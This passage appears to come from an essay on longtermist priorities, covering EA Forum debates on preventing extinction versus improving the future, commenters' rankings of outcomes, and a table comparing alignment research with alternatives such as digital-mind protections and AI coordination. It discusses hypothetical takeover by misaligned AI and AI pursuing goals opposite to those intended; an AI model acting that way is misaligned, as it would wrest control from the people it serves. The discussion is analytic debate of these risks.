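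The article still treats existential risk as important, and proposes adding other decisions that could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. Critics doubt that anyone can improve those decisions in a predictable and lasting way. Forethought responds with its case for lock-in, and also argues that if only extinction has lasting effects, there is no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover that leaves a civilisation of machines. People who accept the critics' objection would therefore have to give up one of the main arguments for alignment.

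### The debate of March 2025

The Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on this choice from 17 to 23 March 2025. In *Announcing*, Tremlett (2025) asked whether the next talented person or donor would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by improving the futures in which we survive. Users marked on a scale how strongly they agreed or disagreed that preventing extinction was better, and could explain their positions.

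"Our" referred to all intelligent life originating on Earth, so if AI systems killed every human but went on to live good lives, this would not count as extinction. Most alignment work therefore counted as improving the future, and a contributor quoted on *Existential Choices Debate Week* predicted that few people who understood the question would prioritise preventing extinction. At least one voter ignored the definition and counted an AI takeover as extinction.

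Among 21 highly rated comments that displayed a vote, 15 favoured improving the future and 6 favoured preventing extinction. People who write popular comments may not be typical voters, and the confusion over the definition makes the numbers harder to interpret, so the commenters' reasons are more useful than the counts. At least three of the six who favoured preventing extinction did so because they doubted that anyone could predictably improve the future, not because they thought improving it was unimportant. Several who favoured improving the future expected survival to be bad or were unsure that it would be good, and one compared the likely treatment of digital minds to that of livestock.

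*Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) announced a written discussion to which the Forum had invited five people, including the philosophers William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen. One participant thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, while another's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely.

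They also discussed which work other people would do anyway. The United States government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that cutting a tenth of a percentage point from the risk of everyone in the country dying is worth more than $1 trillion. If the danger became obvious, governments might spend enormous sums on it, but they would have no similar incentive to make good use of distant galaxies. A critic replied that officials use the $10 million figure for small decisions about safety and that it is a poor guide to what a country would pay. Governments spend far less than the figure implies on preventing catastrophes, so the argument is better evidence of how spending might grow than of what is neglected now.

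In a comment on Tremlett's announcement, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly ranked several outcomes from best to worst. He put the complete destruction of life on Earth above a takeover by misaligned AI, because he thought aliens had about an even chance of settling most of the space we could have reached and would probably share more of our preferences than the AI would. He ranked a takeover above a universe that stayed empty for ever, and put various suffering risks last. His ranking shows that people can think an AI takeover is worse than some kinds of extinction without holding a suffering-focused view.

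Some users objected to holding the debate at all. They argued that few projects affect only one side of the question, and that publicly weighing extinction against other problems would alienate people whose help effective altruists need. The first objection is strong in practice, since preventing an arms race, for example, could both reduce extinction risk and improve the future.

### Why attention has moved away from extinction

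A year later, in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) described a shift she had noticed among longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. Ten years earlier, most of those she knew had wanted to prevent human extinction. By May 2026, many were more concerned that a few people might use AI to seize extreme power.

She suggests three developments that might justify the change. First, AI systems now understand vague human requests fairly well, so a future run by an AI with utterly alien goals seems less likely. An AI could still understand people's wishes without sharing them, however. Second, AI progress has been fast enough to outpace governments but slow enough for ambitious people to anticipate it and plan. Third, the United States government has become more hostile to safety laws and less respectful of the separation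 of powers than she expected.

Hutchinson also worries that social pressures have influenced longtermists' priorities. Conflicts at AI companies have made the pursuit of power more vivid, American politics has become more divided, and concern about dictatorship appeals to more people than concern about extinction. She is inclined to give power concentration more weight than she used to, but is unsure how much more, because she still has a strong intuition that most actions have no predictable effect on the distant future.

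MacAskill replied that preventing an AI takeover was never mainly about extinction in the relevant sense, since the AI would still settle space. He thinks the human species would have at least a 50 per cent chance, and perhaps 80 per cent or more, of surviving a takeover until after 2100, because keeping some humans alive would take almost none of an AI's resources. He estimates a less than 1 per cent chance that something will happen by 2100 to stop life from Earth ever reaching the stars, but a more than 50 per cent chance that something will meaningfully change how good its future is. He accepts that the second figure should be lower for changes people can predict.

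MacAskill also reported a survey from a meeting in February 2026, in which participants ranked causes by where they would send a very capable person. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned AI second. Biological risks came fifth, the welfare and rights of AI systems seventh, and the governance of space last of nine. Only 16 people answered, and he warned that they might not be representative. If their answers are at all typical, the shift in focus away from extinction has not yet brought much attention to AI welfare and rights or to space governance, two of the subjects that matter most for suffering risks.

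Another commenter suggested that longtermists might have become more worried about suffering risks. Hutchinson doubted that this explained the change, because she thinks the strongest arguments for that worry concern misaligned AI, not humans with too much power. She may be right about people's motives, but a sadistic or fanatical ruler with obedient AI could also cause vast suffering, so people who want to prevent it have their own reason to oppose extreme concentrations of power.

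### Alignment and its alternatives

For someone who is unsure which moral view is right, the best projects do good according to several views and are unlikely to backfire. The table compares alignment with four alternatives. The judgements about certainty are rough and concern only whether the work would reduce suffering.

| Work | Who would benefit | How certain is it to reduce suffering? | Main way it could backfire |
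|---|---|---|---|
| General alignment research | People who want humans to keep control, and other minds if the AI has humane values | Uncertain | A near miss, or obedience to cruel or careless owners |
| Targeted research on suffering risks | Victims of the worst futures | Fairly certain, if it finds measures that work | A safeguard that fails or creates new dangers |
| Protections for digital minds | Digital minds, if they can feel | Moderately certain | Rules that permanently exclude some minds |
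| Wider moral concern | Animals, digital minds and other neglected beings | Moderately uncertain | Hostile reactions, or threats that exploit the concern |
| International coordination on AI | Nearly everyone alive, and most future minds | Fairly certain | A world authority that locks in bad values |

General alignment research has the broadest support among people worried about AI, but supporters of suffering-focused ethics expect it to do little to reduce suffering unless researchers try to avoid the worst failures. Suppose research aimed at those failures cut the chance that an AI pursues the opposite of its intended goal from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. Someone who mainly wants a paradise would gain very little, because the chance of success would rise by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but for someone who wants to prevent the worst suffering, this might achieve more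 than anything else they could do. Both can therefore support the research while disagreeing about how many people should work on it.

Legal protections for digital minds could help even if alignment succeeds, because an obedient AI might otherwise build workers that suffer. They would also matter to people who care about happiness, since a mind with rights has a better chance of a good life. But a law passed too early might leave out simple minds, as might a definition of suffering written into an AI's goals. Strict rules would also be a burden with no benefit if digital minds cannot feel. Temporary laws reduce both dangers, but only while governments can still revise them.

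In his 2013 essay, Tomasik argued for a broader approach, spreading values. He thought that building support for *utilitronium*, matter arranged to produce as much wellbeing as possible, would do far more good than reducing extinction risk, even if reducing that risk was also good. His reasons were that fewer people were promoting utilitronium and that values seemed easier to change than the probability of extinction. He admitted that support for such ideas depends largely on factors nobody controls. Another problem is that values compete. A participant in the 2025 discussion described attempts to change civilisation's trajectory, somewhat cynically, as long-term power grabs by people with particular values. Concern for any being that can suffer is less open to this criticism than support for utilitronium, because it is compatible with many ideas of a good future.

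Wider moral concern would be less urgent if a future that went well for humans also went well for everyone else. The Forum chose this claim as the basis of another debate in March 2026, introduced in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026). The growth of factory farming is good evidence against the claim.

Supporters of suffering-focused ethics consider policy work to prevent an AI arms race especially promising, because careful development benefits people with almost any values. It gives researchers more time to notice mistakes and makes war and threats between rivals less likely. People can support this work without deciding how much happiness would outweigh torture. An international agreement on limits that several countries can check and revise would preserve most of these benefits, whereas a single authority strong enough to enforce peace for ever could make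 its own moral mistakes permanent.
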